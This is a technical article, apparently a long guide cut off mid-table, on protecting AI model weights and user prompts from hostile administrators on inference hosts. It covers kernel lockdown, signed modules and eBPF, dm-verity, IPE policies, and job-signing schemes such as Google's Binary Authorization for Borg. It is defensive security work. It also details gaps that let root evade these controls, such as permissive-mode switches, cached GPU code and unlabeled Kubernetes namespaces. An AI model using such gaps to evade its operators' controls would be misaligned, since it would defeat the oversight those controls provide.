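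- The host can sign it. On Ubuntu, a tool called DKMS can compile the driver on the machine after each kernel update and sign it with a private key stored in a local file.

Signing kernel modules on the host removes most of the protection that signing provides, because root can read the private key and use it to sign a hostile module. An inspector who checks only that every module has a valid signature would miss the hostile one.

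The kernel keeps the certificates it accepts in keyrings, protected lists in its memory. The built-in keyring contains certificates compiled into the kernel, so whoever builds the kernel chooses them. Root can add a certificate to the secondary keyring while the system is running, but only if an already trusted key has signed it. Depending on the distributor's settings, the kernel may also accept Machine Owner Keys or certificates from the firmware's allowed list, in which case someone with access to the firmware menu can decide which drivers load.

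The strictest arrangement is to build the kernel and the GPU driver together, sign the modules with a key made for that one build, and then destroy the private key. If the kernel accepts no other keys, nobody can then sign another module for it, including the person who built it. But every driver update requires a new kernel image and a restart.

Suppose an engineer installs an unsigned driver update on the eight-GPU host that serves the 400 GB model. The model may keep running because the old module is still in memory, but at the next restart the kernel rejects the new one. The server starts and accepts logins, but the inference program can't find any GPUs. The engineer then has to sign the module or reinstall the previous version. If the same update has gone to a thousand hosts, somebody will probably suggest turning off Secure Boot to get them working. Restarting one host before continuing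 the rollout would reveal the problem with little disruption.

Root can also load any signed driver built for the running kernel, including an older version of a driver with a known vulnerability, and use it to attack the kernel. The owner has to revoke vulnerable drivers or, if the signing key is specific to one kernel build, move to a new kernel image.

### What root can still do

The table applies lockdown to six things that root might try on the same host. The answers are the same in both modes.

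| Root's action | Does lockdown stop it? | Result on the host |
|---|---|---|
| Load a kernel module | Yes, unless the module has a valid signature | Root cannot add a driver that hides a copying program |
| Write to kernel memory through /dev/mem | Yes | Root cannot patch out the code that records root's actions |
| Start another kernel with kexec | Yes, unless that kernel has a valid signature | Root cannot switch to a kernel without lockdown, unless a signed one is available |
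| Inspect an ordinary process | No | Root can read prompts, and any weights in main memory, from the inference program |
| Use the GPU through its approved driver | No | Root can load the weights into a different program that has no safety filter |
| Reboot | No | The model goes offline, and Secure Boot checks what starts next |

Under lockdown, root still has broad power over ordinary programs. Root can copy the weight file, replace the inference program, or attach a debugger to that program and make it copy weights back from the GPUs. This is true even in confidentiality mode, which hides the kernel's memory but not the memory of ordinary programs.

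Lockdown is worth having because the kernel enforces the other restrictions on root, such as rules about which programs may run, and root could remove all of them by patching the kernel. One reader of the mjg59 post questioned the use of an unaltered kernel if root could still change everything above it, and by itself it is of limited use to an AI company worried about its weights.

### What lockdown costs

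Linux has no reliable way to mark which parts of kernel memory hold secrets, so confidentiality mode blocks access to all of it, including through tools that engineers use for legitimate work. For example, if the inference program stalls every few minutes, an engineer would normally place probes in the kernel to find out whether the delay comes from storage, the network or the GPU driver. Confidentiality mode prevents this and also limits profiling tools that sample kernel activity.

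Garrett considered two ways around this. Developers could tag the memory that holds secrets, but he had tried something similar for ordinary programs and found it hard. Distributors could instead exempt signed tracing tools from the restrictions, but that would be complicated. He advised general-purpose distributions to use only integrity mode, because confidentiality mode's drawbacks outweigh the protection it adds. He expected people who needed confidentiality mode to enable it themselves.

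An accelerator host that serves a valuable model is the kind of special case he had in mind, but confidentiality mode is worthwhile there only if the kernel holds a secret that root cannot obtain some other way. A company could use it on production hosts and keep integrity mode on a few test machines, where tracing tools are available and engineers can reproduce faults.

Integrity mode disrupts less legitimate work than confidentiality mode. A hardware developer commenting on Garrett's post could no longer turn on a driver's debugging messages, and another reader could no longer lower his processor's voltage. On servers, integrity mode is more likely to break vendor utilities that write directly to devices, such as the firmware updater that Dell's customers could not run. Debuggers that repair a fault by writing to kernel memory also stop working. Live patches, which correct a kernel flaw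 without a restart, usually arrive as modules, so they still load if a trusted party has signed them. An engineer who writes an emergency patch must have it signed before loading it.

### The dispute over eBPF programs

Module signing doesn't cover eBPF programs, which are small programs that root can load into a running kernel to filter network traffic, measure performance or enforce security rules. The kernel's verifier checks that each program is safe to run, but not who wrote it, and neither lockdown mode requires these programs to be signed. They are much less powerful than modules, but root could still use one to copy users' prompts out of the inference program's memory.

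Signing BPF programs is harder than signing kernel modules. Linux kernel documentation's *BPF signing* explains that details of the running machine have to go into a program before the kernel loads it. These details differ from one kernel to another, so a signature on the developer's original build would no longer match.

BPF developers solved this by signing a loader, which is a small program whose own bytes never change. The loader reads a block of data containing the real programs, adapts them to the machine and installs them. The patch series *Signed BPF programs* gives the original form of the signature, where L is the loader, D is its data, H is a hash and || means joining:

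signature = Sig(L || H(D))

The kernel checked a signature that covered both the loader and H(D), the expected hash of the data. The loader then hashed the data and compared the result with H(D). This scheme was in the main Linux source tree by December 2025.

Microsoft wanted the kernel to do the whole check, so it proposed Hornet, a Linux security module (LSM), which is a component that the kernel consults before sensitive operations. Under Hornet, the signature also covers hashes of the program's data, and the kernel compares those hashes itself. In *Reintroduce Hornet LSM*, Microsoft engineer Blaise Boscaccy (2026) argued that the accepted scheme could produce misleading logs, because an entry might record a verified signature when the kernel had checked only the loader and not yet the programs it would install. He also described a possible race in which someone alters the data after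 the kernel has saved its hash, and the loader accepts the altered version.

Paul Moore, who maintains the LSM framework, was concerned about the work the scheme left to administrators. In Moore (2026), *-next status as at v7.1-rc6*, he asked how an administrator could know whether a loader's checking code had a bug, especially if the loader came from another company. With Hornet, nobody would need to inspect each loader.

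The BPF developers had rejected an earlier version of Hornet in May 2025. One objection in the thread *Introducing Hornet LSM* was that Hornet read BPF instructions from outside the BPF code, so a new instruction could make it fail. Another was that Hornet had its own race condition, because a user could swap the data after Hornet read it and before the verifier did. KP Singh, a BPF developer, wanted to keep the signing logic within BPF and let existing security modules decide how to act on the result. Daniel Borkmann, another BPF developer, called Hornet's purpose a tiny niche because Microsoft had said it needed Hornet for network cards in its Azure cloud.

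Singh and Blaise Boscaccy also disagreed about whether root was the threat. Singh had argued that signed BPF programs make little sense unless the software that loads them is trustworthy. Boscaccy replied that untrusted root was the problem he had set out to solve. A company trying to limit its own administrators has to assume, as Boscaccy did, that root can't be trusted.

Linus Torvalds, who decides what goes into Linux, announced on 2 June 2026 that he would never merge Hornet. Moore answered that Hornet changed no BPF code and only called one BPF function to get a hash, while parts of the networking code reached much further into BPF. In a second message he asked Torvalds to explain his reasons. He added that his side had worked with the BPF developers for over a year, and that the developers' solution ignored his side's requirements.

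On 4 June, Torvalds (2026) replied that he was not competent to choose between the two ways of checking hashes, so he had to rely on the maintainers. Three BPF maintainers had rejected Hornet and suggested alternatives, which he had not seen its supporters try. He also saw no point in a security module checking whether a program's signature had passed, since a program that failed would not load anyway.

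Torvalds had good reason to defer to the code's maintainers, but his point about failed signatures covers only part of the problem. The kernel rejects a program with a bad signature but still loads one with no signature. To keep out unsigned programs, a security module must therefore be able to check whether a valid signature was present. Boscaccy's complaint about logs was also about timing, because under the accepted scheme a signature could pass before the data was checked.

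### What changed after the refusal

Within weeks, the BPF side changed its own scheme to address the timing problem. The July 2026 patch series *Verify BPF signed loader at load time* removes the check from the loader and has the kernel verify the loader and its data together:

signature = Sig(L || D)

If someone changes one byte of the data, the check now fails before any security module decides whether to admit the program. The kernel also requires the data to be tied to that particular loader and frozen, which prevents further changes from outside. Hornet was not merged into the kernel, but its supporters got the in-kernel check they had asked for. *shirudo* (Fastabend, Borkmann and Mutsuzaki), presented at a Linux conference later in 2026, lists the revised scheme among recent additions to the kernel.

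Another addition, a keyring used only for BPF, addresses who chooses the signing key. The program that asks the kernel to load BPF code can name the keyring used to check the code's signature. Critics in *bpftool*, an earlier patch discussion, warned that an attacker who edited that program could choose a different keyring. The new keyring starts empty, and it is sealed unless a boot option leaves it open for the start-up software to add keys. With that option on, a further Borkmann patch makes the kernel refuse any keyring supplied by the program requesting the load.

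According to the kernel documentation, an unsigned BPF program still loads as before unless a security module refuses it, and no security module included with Linux yet refuses unsigned programs. A company can write its own rule as a BPF program, but then has to stop root from removing it. Tux Machines' *LWN on Linux Kernel* (2026) reports that the kernel can remove a BPF security program when the software that loaded it closes or crashes, and that someone may be able to disrupt the program by altering its stored data. Christian Brauner, a kernel developer, has asked for protection against both.

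A company could stop root from changing the running kernel through eBPF by building the kernel without it, but would lose a fast way to block newly discovered flaws. Fastabend and colleagues cite an operator that used eBPF to block a kernel flaw called CopyFail across its fleet in 26 to 30 hours, although it normally restarts its machines on a four-week cycle. This kind of repair has limits. In the team's own experiment with AI-written detectors, 317 of 489 vulnerabilities had detectors that loaded and passed their tests, but the team had only 30 verified mitigations, often with side effects.

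OpenAI and Cisco released a system of this kind, called Shirudo, in November 2026. It loads signed BPF programs that block attacks on known flaws, and records each change in the TPM. It is designed to start a controlling program early in the boot that decides whether to allow each BPF request, including those from root. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Cisco Release Open-Source Tool to Shield Unpatched Linux Systems* describes it as pre-release software that needs a specially patched kernel for production use.

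Enforcing signatures also stops BPF tools that many operators already use. Cruzado reports in *Cisco and OpenAI Launch Shirudo for Linux Runtime Security* that on a host where Shirudo enforces its controls, Cilium's networking will not start and the monitoring tools Tetragon and Falco cannot load their BPF programs. An operator whose cluster depends on Cilium for networking would have to replace it before turning on enforcement.

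## Allowing only approved programs to run

Lockdown stops root from changing the kernel, but root can still copy any program onto an inference host and start it. An unaltered kernel can block unapproved programs by checking each program before running it. This requires a way to verify that a file is genuine and a policy on which files may run.

### Protecting a whole disk image

dm-verity is a Linux feature that detects changes to a read-only disk image. A host could instead hash the whole image at start-up, but it would have to read all of it first and would miss any later change. dm-verity hashes the image in small blocks, so the kernel can check each block when a program reads it from the disk.

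For example, someone building a 16 GiB image that contains the operating system, GPU driver and inference program can divide it into 4 KiB blocks. Each block can hold 128 SHA-256 hashes of 32 bytes. The builder hashes every data block, packs the hashes into new blocks, and repeats the process on the new blocks until only one block remains.

| Level | Number of 4 KiB blocks | Contents |
|---|---|---|
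| Data | 4,194,304 | The disk image |
| Hashes of the data blocks | 32,768 | 128 hashes in each block |
| Hashes of those blocks | 256 | 128 hashes in each block |
| Hashes of those blocks | 2 | 128 hashes in each block |
| Top block | 1 | 2 hashes |

The 33,027 hash blocks take up about 129 MiB, less than 1% of the image's size. The hash of the top block, called the root hash, identifies the whole image in 32 bytes.

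Suppose root overwrites one block of the inference program on the underlying disk. When the kernel next reads that block from the disk, its hash doesn't match the stored one, and the read fails. Root could replace the stored hash too, but this changes the block that contains it, which then no longer matches its own hash in the level above. Root can keep replacing hashes up to the top block, but that block's hash still has to match the root hash the kernel received when it set up the volume.

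The protection therefore depends on where the root hash came from. The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page describes two ways to protect the hash. The company can put it on a verified kernel command line, such as one inside a signed unified kernel image. Alternatively, an approver can sign it. The kernel then checks the signature when it creates the volume, by default against the certificates compiled into the kernel.

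Some dm-verity options weaken the protection. With ignore_corruption, the kernel logs a bad block but still lets programs read it. With check_at_most_once, it checks each data block only on the first read, so it can miss changes that root makes while the system is running. An inspector should test whether the host still treats programs as approved when they come from a volume set up with a genuine signed root hash, altered data and ignore_corruption.

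### Checking individual files

Changing even one byte of a dm-verity image requires building a new image with a new root hash. For files that need separate updates on a writable disk, Linux has fs-verity, which builds the same kind of hash tree for a single file. The Linux kernel documentation page *fs-verity* gives the tree's size as about 1/127 of a large file's, so the 400 GB weight file would need a tree of a little over 3 GB. Enabling fs-verity makes the file's contents permanently read-only. Root can still delete the file and replace it with a different one, so a separate mechanism has to decide which files to accept.

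fs-verity can attach a signature to a file, which the kernel checks against a dedicated keyring. However, root can add certificates to that keyring. An administrator could enrol their own certificate and sign any program, unless the start-up software closes the keyring first. The documentation advises great care with this feature. Listing the exact digests of approved files in a signed policy avoids the problem, at the cost of a new policy for every update.

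IMA appraisal, which the kernel can also use to check modules under lockdown, instead relies on a signature stored in an extended attribute, a small label attached to the file. When a program tries to open or run the file, the kernel hashes the contents and denies access if the signature doesn't match. Root can't freely add keys, because IMA's keyring accepts only certificates signed by a key the kernel already trusts. According to *IMA and EVM Concepts* in the IMA documentation, those trusted keys can include Machine Owner Keys, so console access to the boot menu may again be enough to bypass the check.

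Two settings can leave IMA much weaker than it looks:

- The label can contain a plain hash instead of a signature. The kernel then updates the hash after a permitted write, even in enforcing mode, so root can edit a program and end up with a valid label.
- The typical starting policy checks all files owned by root, as IMA documentation's *IMA Policy* explains. Root could presumably avoid the check by giving a hostile program to another user before running it.

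IMA hashes a file at first access, whereas dm-verity and fs-verity check data each time it is read from disk. A hostile storage device could therefore supply the genuine file for IMA's check and an altered version when the program later loads more of its code. A company can combine IMA with fs-verity by having IMA require a signed fs-verity digest before a program runs.

### A signed policy for the inference host

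Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE) is a Linux security module that decides which files may run based on how the system protects them, so an administrator can't make a program acceptable by renaming or moving it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)* describes rules based on dm-verity, fs-verity, and whether a file came from the initial file system.

A companion developer guide in the Linux kernel documentation explains why IMA's policy was not enough for the system that prompted IPE. The designers wanted a signed policy that resisted rollback to earlier versions, could be replaced without a restart, and could revoke previously approved software. They also chose a plain-text format so that the person signing a policy can read it.

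Here is a possible policy for the host that serves the 400 GB model, with WITHDRAWN standing for the root hash of an old image with a known flaw:

```
policy_name=Inference_Host policy_version=1.4.0
DEFAULT action=DENY
op=EXECUTE dmverity_roothash=sha256:WITHDRAWN action=DENY
op=KMODULE dmverity_roothash=sha256:WITHDRAWN action=DENY
op=FIRMWARE dmverity_roothash=sha256:WITHDRAWN action=DENY
op=EXECUTE dmverity_signature=TRUE action=ALLOW
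op=KMODULE dmverity_signature=TRUE action=ALLOW
op=FIRMWARE dmverity_signature=TRUE action=ALLOW
```

EXECUTE covers programs and the shared libraries they load, KMODULE covers kernel modules such as the GPU driver, and FIRMWARE covers files that drivers load into devices. The kernel reads the rules from top to bottom and stops at the first match. The rules denying the withdrawn image have to come before the general permission because the image's signature is still valid. If no rule matches, the default applies, so this host also refuses to load replacement kernels through kexec.

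The table shows how the kernel would apply this policy to four events.

| Event | What IPE evaluates | Deciding rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The approved inference program starts | The program and its libraries, all on a signed volume | Allow EXECUTE from signed volumes | It runs |
| Root copies a program to a writable folder and launches it | A file with no dm-verity protection | Default denial | The kernel refuses and logs the attempt |
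| The approved Python interpreter reads an unapproved script | The interpreter, but not the script | Allow EXECUTE from signed volumes | The script runs |
| A program generates machine code at run time | Executable memory with no file behind it | Default denial | The kernel refuses, and the program may crash |

The copied program won't launch even if it is identical to an approved one, because the approval applies to the signed volume. Root can't get around this by mounting a new disk or building another dm-verity volume, since neither would have a valid signature. The documentation's sample log shows that a library was blocked in the same way when a program tried to load it from an unapproved disk.

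Root could still copy the weights with an approved program. If the signed image includes cp, the standard copying command, root can run it on the weight file, because IPE has no rule for reading ordinary data. The image should therefore leave out copying tools, network clients, debuggers and anything else the inference service doesn't need.

IPE also checks code only when a program loads it or makes memory executable. Root may be able to change an approved program afterwards by writing directly to its memory, as a debugger does. Linux's Yama security module can prevent one process from attaching to another, and root can't undo its strictest setting without a restart.

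### Old policies and the off switch

The kernel accepts a new IPE policy only if it is signed by a key the kernel trusts. Some kernels are built to also trust Machine Owner Keys and keys on the firmware's allowed list, as they can be for kernel modules. A company that doesn't want firmware administrators to be able to approve policies should turn off trust in these additional keys when building the kernel.

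Version numbers prevent an administrator from reactivating an old, more permissive policy while the host is running. However, the version resets to 0.0.0 when the kernel restarts, so for a short time the kernel would accept any signed policy. The company can close this gap by building a minimal policy into the kernel that trusts only the initial file system, whose programs load the current policy before starting the rest of the system. If the kernel and initial file system are both part of a signed unified kernel image, an administrator should have no opportunity to load an old policy first. They could still boot an older signed image that contains an old policy, so the company also needs to revoke old images.

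A policy with a high version number can still be unsafe. If an engineer signs an "allow everything" policy as version 9.0.0 to investigate a fault on a test machine, every production host that trusts the same key will accept it. Test machines should therefore have their own signing key.

IPE has a permissive mode, which logs violations without blocking them. This is useful before a rollout, because the log shows which legitimate programs the policy would break. However, IPE does not restrict administrators on a host in permissive mode, and root can normally switch to that mode by writing a zero to a control file, even if the policy is signed.

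According to the documentation, when a system such as SELinux is also active, writing to IPE's control files requires the CAP_MAC_ADMIN privilege, which root normally has. The company has to withhold this privilege from every process an administrator can control. For example, the start-up software could load the policy and then permanently give up the privilege for itself and everything it starts later. Every policy change would then need a restart. Alternatively, SELinux could reserve the privilege for one update program, but that program and the SELinux policy would become part of the trusted computing base.

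The boot option ipe.enforce=0 also selects permissive mode, so the kernel command line needs protection too. Changing the mode on a running host creates an audit record, which is useful if the host sends its records to a machine that the administrator doesn't control.

### Scripts and interpreters

The Python script in the table ran because the kernel treated it as a text file being opened by an approved program. The kernel handles Python reading a script much as it handles Python reading a list of prompts. The script can copy weights, open network connections and call functions in approved libraries, so it can do most of what an unapproved program could.

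Linux 6.14 lets interpreters check a script with the kernel before running it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* (2024) describes how an interpreter passes the open file to the kernel with a flag called AT_EXECVE_CHECK. The kernel applies its usual rules, including IPE's, and returns whether it would allow the file to run, without running it. The interpreter has to act on the result, and one that doesn't make the check can run any script it can read.

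A company can also set two restrictions on each process and lock them so that the process can't remove them. The first instructs interpreters to run only script files that pass the check, and the second instructs them to refuse typed commands and code supplied as an argument. The documentation recommends both for services that should run only trusted scripts even when their users are untrusted, which fits an inference host whose administrator may be hostile. These settings also work only if the interpreter is written to follow them. A company that builds its own interpreter can make it enforce both restrictions regardless of the settings, which is safer.

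Standard Python may not get this feature soon. In the Python discussion forum thread *Adding support for Linux IMA (Integrity Measurement Architecture)*, a contributor proposed adding it to cover scripts passed to the interpreter, imported modules and commands typed directly into Python. Someone replied that the change would probably not be considered, partly because it would imply a promise of complete security that the project didn't have the staff to keep. The proposer had also found little sign of progress in other interpreters, such as the bash shell.

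The reply suggested using audit hooks instead. *PEP 578* (Dower, 2018) specified these for Python 3.8 so that security tools could monitor and optionally block what Python does. A company could build a version of Python that registers a hook before start-up and checks each script and module with the kernel. This would take substantial work because Python can get code from many places. For example, some older model files use Python's pickle format, which can run code when a program loads the file. An unmodified shell elsewhere in the image would undo much of the benefit.

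If the script is on a writable disk, someone can also change it after the kernel's check but before the interpreter reads it. In *Add O_DENY_WRITE (complement AT_EXECVE_CHECK)*, Salaün (2025) proposed letting interpreters block writes to the file during this period. Christian Brauner objected that applications should solve the problem themselves, and that making arbitrary files unwritable would probably break existing software. Salaün agreed that his proposal was not a good approach but wanted to find another.

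Aleksa Sarai, an engineer at SUSE, pointed out in the same discussion that people who need this protection would probably use dm-verity or fs-verity, which make the script read-only anyway. That seems the best solution for an inference host, because the Python files can go in the same signed image as the interpreter and nobody needs to edit them between releases.

### Code generated at run time

Some programs write new machine code into memory and then run it, usually to make a calculation faster. IPE can't verify this code because the code doesn't come from a file whose signature or hash the kernel could check. If the policy denies by default, the kernel refuses to make the memory executable. The documentation gives older versions of libffi, a library that Python can use to call functions written in C, as an example.

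IPE's current rules can't allow generated code only for approved programs. IPE's file properties are all false for generated code, just as they are for an unsigned program in a temporary folder, so a rule loose enough to admit the generated code would also admit the unsigned program. The company has to either turn off run-time compilation on the main processor or accept that IPE no longer blocks unapproved programs.

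AI software often compiles code for the GPU as well. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, can analyse a model while it runs and produce GPU code suited to that model and chip. The kernel documentation doesn't mention GPUs, but judging from how IPE works, it would probably neither block this code nor verify it. The main processor treats GPU code as data. A program builds the code or reads it from a file, then passes it to the driver, which sends it to the GPU. The main processor never needs to execute that memory, so IPE would have nothing to check.

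An administrator could exploit this without launching an unapproved program. Compilers often save GPU code in a cache on a writable disk so that programs start faster next time. If the inference program loads this code without verifying it, an administrator could replace a cached file with code that also copies users' prompts to another part of GPU memory. They would still need a way to get the prompts off the machine, but every program on the host would have passed IPE's checks.

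The safest arrangement is to compile the GPU code before release, put it in the signed image and configure the inference program to load it only from there. This also avoids a compatibility problem, because some GPU compilers build a small library that the main processor uses to launch the GPU code, and IPE would block that library if it were in a writable cache. However, the company has to compile for every GPU type and model configuration it plans to use. If a request needs a combination the company did not compile, the service has to use slower general-purpose code or reject the request.

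### Inference hosts and research clusters

The IPE documentation says the module works best on machines with a fixed purpose, where the owner supplies all the software and configuration. A production inference host comes close to this. It may run the same release for weeks, and no customer needs to install anything on it. A container system usually unpacks programs onto a writable disk, where the sample policy would block them. The company can instead put the inference program in the main image or give its container a separate signed dm-verity volume.

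A research cluster has almost the opposite needs, because its users are there to run new code. The comparison below is an inference from IPE's rules and typical working practices.

| | Fixed inference host | Research cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes | With each release | Many times a day |
| Compiled programs and libraries | All in the signed image | Users build their own |
| Python | Approved scripts only | New scripts and typed commands |
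| GPU code | Compiled before release | Often compiled during the job |
| Effect of the sample policy | Blocks most software an administrator brings in | Blocks users' compiled code but not their Python scripts |

Suppose 60 researchers each run 20 versions of their code a day. If an approver spends five minutes on each version, the company needs 100 hours of review every day. It could sign submissions automatically instead, but the signature would then show only that a file came through the build service. Automatic signing still has some value because the service can record who submitted each file before signing it, and host administrators can't run compiled programs that bypass this record.

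A research cluster can also apply the rules for kernel modules and firmware without restricting users' programs. The GPU driver changes much less often than the experiments, and researchers rarely need to load their own driver. IPE allows a separate default for each operation, so the cluster could permit any program to run while accepting kernel modules only from a signed volume.

Neither arrangement stops a researcher's Python script from copying weights that the job is allowed to read. The company therefore has to rely more on limiting which weights a research job can open and where it can send data. It should also keep research jobs off the production inference hosts, because a shared machine needs a policy loose enough for research code, and that policy would also apply to the administrator of the inference service.

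The inference policy does not protect against malicious developers who are authorised to sign, because IPE trusts everyone with an accepted signing key. IPE's threat model also excludes attacks on the kernel.

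## Requiring review and signatures for configuration and jobs

A signed disk image limits which programs can run on an inference host, but what an approved program does still depends on its settings. When a typical inference server starts, it reads the location of the weights, the address of the log server, whether to record full prompts, and which safety filter to apply. An administrator who can edit those settings can make the approved program send every prompt to their own machine. IPE would not block this because it checks programs, not command-line arguments or ordinary settings files. The program allows these changes because operators have good reasons to move logs, or to record full prompts while they investigate a problem.

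A company can handle settings the way it handles code. Someone other than the author reviews each change, an authorised approver signs the result, and the machine rejects anything without a valid signature. The kind of setting determines when a machine can check the signature.

| Configuration | Examples | When a machine can check the signature |
|---|---|---|
| Host settings | Kernel options, firewall rules, the list of services to start | At boot, if the settings are inside the signed kernel image or signed disk image |
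| Access policies | Which programs may run, which services may read the weight store | When the kernel or the storage service loads the policy, as with IPE |
| Job specifications | Container image, command-line arguments, attached storage | When the scheduler receives the job, before it starts |
| Model and data locations | Path of the weight file, address of the log server | With the job specification, and again when the program opens the file |

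The signature on a job specification covers the path to the model weights but not the contents of the file. Someone who can write to the storage system can therefore put different weights at the same path without invalidating the signature. To prevent this, the specification should also include the weight file's hash. If the file uses fs-verity, the inference program can get its digest from the kernel and compare it with the hash in the specification, which avoids reading all 400 GB before the model starts.

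### How Google checks a job before it starts

Borg is the cluster manager that runs Google's own services, much as Kubernetes does for other companies. Binary Authorization for Borg, or BAB, is a check that Google applies before Borg starts a job. Its purpose is to stop any employee who acts alone, or an intruder using that employee's account, from reaching user data without authorisation. Google Cloud describes the process in a paper last updated in May 2024:

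1. An engineer proposes a change to the source code, and at least one other engineer has to approve it. The owners of the affected system must agree to the change.
2. A central build system compiles the code in an environment that Google keeps separate from the employees who request builds. It then signs a provenance record, which lists the sources, dependencies and build parameters, along with the hashes of the finished files.
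3. Someone submits a job to Borg. The job's configuration names the container image and sets the arguments, flags and other parameters.
4. Borg's central controller asks BAB whether the job meets the policy of the service it will run as.
5. If the job passes, the controller gives it a certificate and starts it. The job uses the certificate to prove its identity to other Google services.

Each service has its own policy, and changes to the policy go through code review. By default, a policy has three requirements. Google must be able to trace the container image back to readable source code, which it keeps for at least 18 months. The code must come from a specified place in the source repository, which generally means that someone has reviewed it. The configuration must go through the same review, so nobody can change a command-line flag on their own at deployment. BAB applies these rules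 even if the person submitting the job has permission to deploy it.

The certificate connects this check to data access. Suppose twelve engineers can deploy jobs as the inference service, and that service may read users' conversations. Without BAB, any of the twelve could deploy a program that copies the conversations out, so the data store's owners in effect have to trust them all. Google describes BAB as a move from trusting a job's identity, and everyone with power over it, to trusting a specific piece of reviewed code. The owners of a data store can require a job to meet particular BAB conditions before it reads anything. Far more than twelve people may be able to propose a code change, but none of them can put one into service alone.

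Review is weaker for software from outside the company. Google checks that an imported change is appropriate, for example that it is the latest version, but often lacks the same review controls for each change outside developers make. This matters for AI services, which usually depend on a large amount of open-source code.

### Blocking a job or only reporting it

BAB's deployment check blocks jobs that break the policy. A separate process examines jobs after they start, at least once a day, and notifies the service's owners of any that do not meet the current policy. This catches jobs that started under an older policy or through an emergency override, but the owners still have to act on the notice.

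A daily check is reasonable for finding an inference server with an outdated safety filter, but it comes too late to stop a job from copying weights. An audit-only check doesn't stop the job either, because it reports unapproved jobs without blocking them.

Google introduced its checks in audit-only mode, often called a dry run, to avoid disrupting production. *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025) reports that the dry run exposed existing problems, such as outdated software, but left the operations team spending more time on repairs than on prevention. New projects now usually begin with enforcement, after a short trial of the rules. Lees and Chuvakin still advise organisations new to the method to start with a dry run, which makes sense for a cluster that already has hundreds of unsigned jobs.

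Borg launches too many jobs for people to review each one, so people review changes and leave the launches to software. Google runs hundreds of thousands of jobs on clusters of up to tens of thousands of machines each. Lees and Chuvakin put the number of containers launched at more than 4 billion a week, or about 6,600 a second. This figure doesn't show how many jobs BAB has refused.

Google (2021) called BAB mandatory for all its production workloads and said it had used the system for more than eight years. The later paper qualifies this. Every Borg service must have a policy, but if the service has no access to sensitive data, its policy may require only that code be traceable, or may turn BAB off. A service with sensitive data can occasionally get an approved exception, and some services opt out of blocking. Because a service can have a policy that enforces little, an inspector should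 ask which services can read the weights and which of those block unapproved jobs.

Google also says that human review before deployment does not suit high-frequency data analysis or the iterative development of machine-learning code. It mentions alternative controls for such work but does not describe any. Such work could be the largest exception to human review at an AI company, since the company's research jobs may use its most valuable weights.

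### From Borg to the SLSA specification

In 2021 Google proposed Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a public framework based on BAB that is now an industry specification. Like BAB, SLSA includes source code review, a signed provenance record, and a comparison of that record with what the software's user expects. It divides its requirements into a build track and a source track.

| Level | Main requirement |
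|---|---|
| Build 1 | A provenance record exists, though it may be easy to forge |
| Build 2 | A hosted build platform creates and signs the record |
| Build 3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the build steps |
| Source 1 | The organisation uses version control |
| Source 2 | The source system preserves the history and records who made each change |
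| Source 3 | The source system continuously enforces the organisation's own rules |
| Source 4 | Two trusted people agree to every change on a protected branch |

An early draft of SLSA covered source code, but version 1.0 dropped it to concentrate on builds. SLSA (2025) restored it as the source track in version 1.2, released in November. A supplier that advertises "SLSA level 3" may therefore be referring only to its build system, which does not guarantee that a second person reviewed the code. The level also does not extend to dependencies, so an inference server at Build level 3 can contain a library with no provenance.

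SLSA makes a good argument for requiring signed records in addition to access control. Permissions that let only a company's build system publish software are very hard to set correctly and maintain, and people tend to end up on the access lists, so the company can't simply trust whatever it finds in the repository. If each file must also come with signed evidence of its origin, a person who gets write access by mistake still can't publish a program that will be accepted.

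The SLSA levels have no equivalent to BAB's policies for individual services, its check on deployment flags or its certificates. SLSA covers build parameters, but not the settings a program receives when it starts. A company can fill part of this gap by keeping job specifications in a repository that meets Source 4, but it also needs a control in the cluster that rejects specifications from anywhere else.

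### Equivalent checks for Kubernetes

Kubernetes can use an admission controller to accept or reject each new or changed job. Google Cloud's guide for its Kubernetes service, *Best practices for AI workload security on GKE*, recommends Binary Authorization, a commercial product that admits only container images with the required signatures. The guide also recommends signing model weights and verifying the signature at deployment. These measures cover the program and the model, but the customer still has to protect the rest of the job specification.

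Open-source tools can make the same check on images. Kyverno, a policy tool for Kubernetes, rejects unsigned images and replaces the name of a signed image with its digest, so nobody can later substitute a different image under the same name. Sigstore's *Kubernetes Policy Controller* checks signatures and provenance records, but by default only in namespaces (named divisions of a cluster) that carry an opt-in label. An administrator who can create an unlabeled namespace or remove the label from an existing one can avoid the check.

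Fewer tools cover the whole job specification. Kyverno's *Verify Manifest Integrity* is a sample policy that requires a signature on each Deployment, the Kubernetes object that describes a long-running service. It leaves one field, the number of copies to run, free for other teams to change. Anyone who adopts the sample should look at three details:

- The policy is in audit mode, so it reports an altered specification without blocking it.
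- It applies only to Deployments. Someone could submit the same container as a one-off job, which the policy would not examine.
- Setting the number of copies to zero shuts a service down. If the service collects logs, an administrator could stop the logging while the signature remains valid.

Kyverno's support for this check is also ending. Kyverno (2026) deprecated the policy type that the sample uses and planned to remove it in version 1.20, which it expected in November 2026. Kyverno promised in the announcement that the newer policy types can do everything the old one could. However, its *Migrating to CEL Policies* lists the validation of signed specifications as unsupported, while image signature checks carry over. A company that follows the announcement could therefore keep its image check and lose its configuration check without noticing. Kyverno provides a count of old policies still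 in the cluster, but the count reaches zero whether the company migrates those policies or deletes them.

Sigstore's *Example k8s admission controller for k8s manifest verification* blocks unsigned settings. In its demonstration, Kubernetes does not create a ConfigMap, an object that stores settings for other programs, until someone signs it. A later attempt to edit one value also fails, and the error message names the changed field. Sigstore describes the project as a small example, and it covers only labelled namespaces, so a company would probably have to develop and maintain its own version.

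The protection these tools give depends on who can change their rules. On an ordinary cluster, a person with full administrative rights can delete an admission rule, start a job it would have blocked, and then restore it. Lees and Chuvakin recommend keeping the policy, the list of trusted signers and the signatures in three separate cloud projects, so that different people can control them. The company should also send Kubernetes's audit log to a system outside the cluster and raise an alarm whenever an admission rule changes.

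### A changed log destination

Suppose a deployment administrator wants to read users' prompts. The administrator takes the approved job specification for the inference server and changes one line:

```
Approved:   log_destination = company-log-server
Submitted:  log_destination = outside-server
```

Everything else is the same, including the program, the weights and the option to log full prompts, which the company had approved for a fault investigation. The table compares a check of the program alone with a check of the whole specification.

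| Item | Submitted value | Binary-only check | Check of the job specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container image | Approved digest | Passes | Passes |
| Provenance record | Company build system, reviewed source | Passes | Passes |
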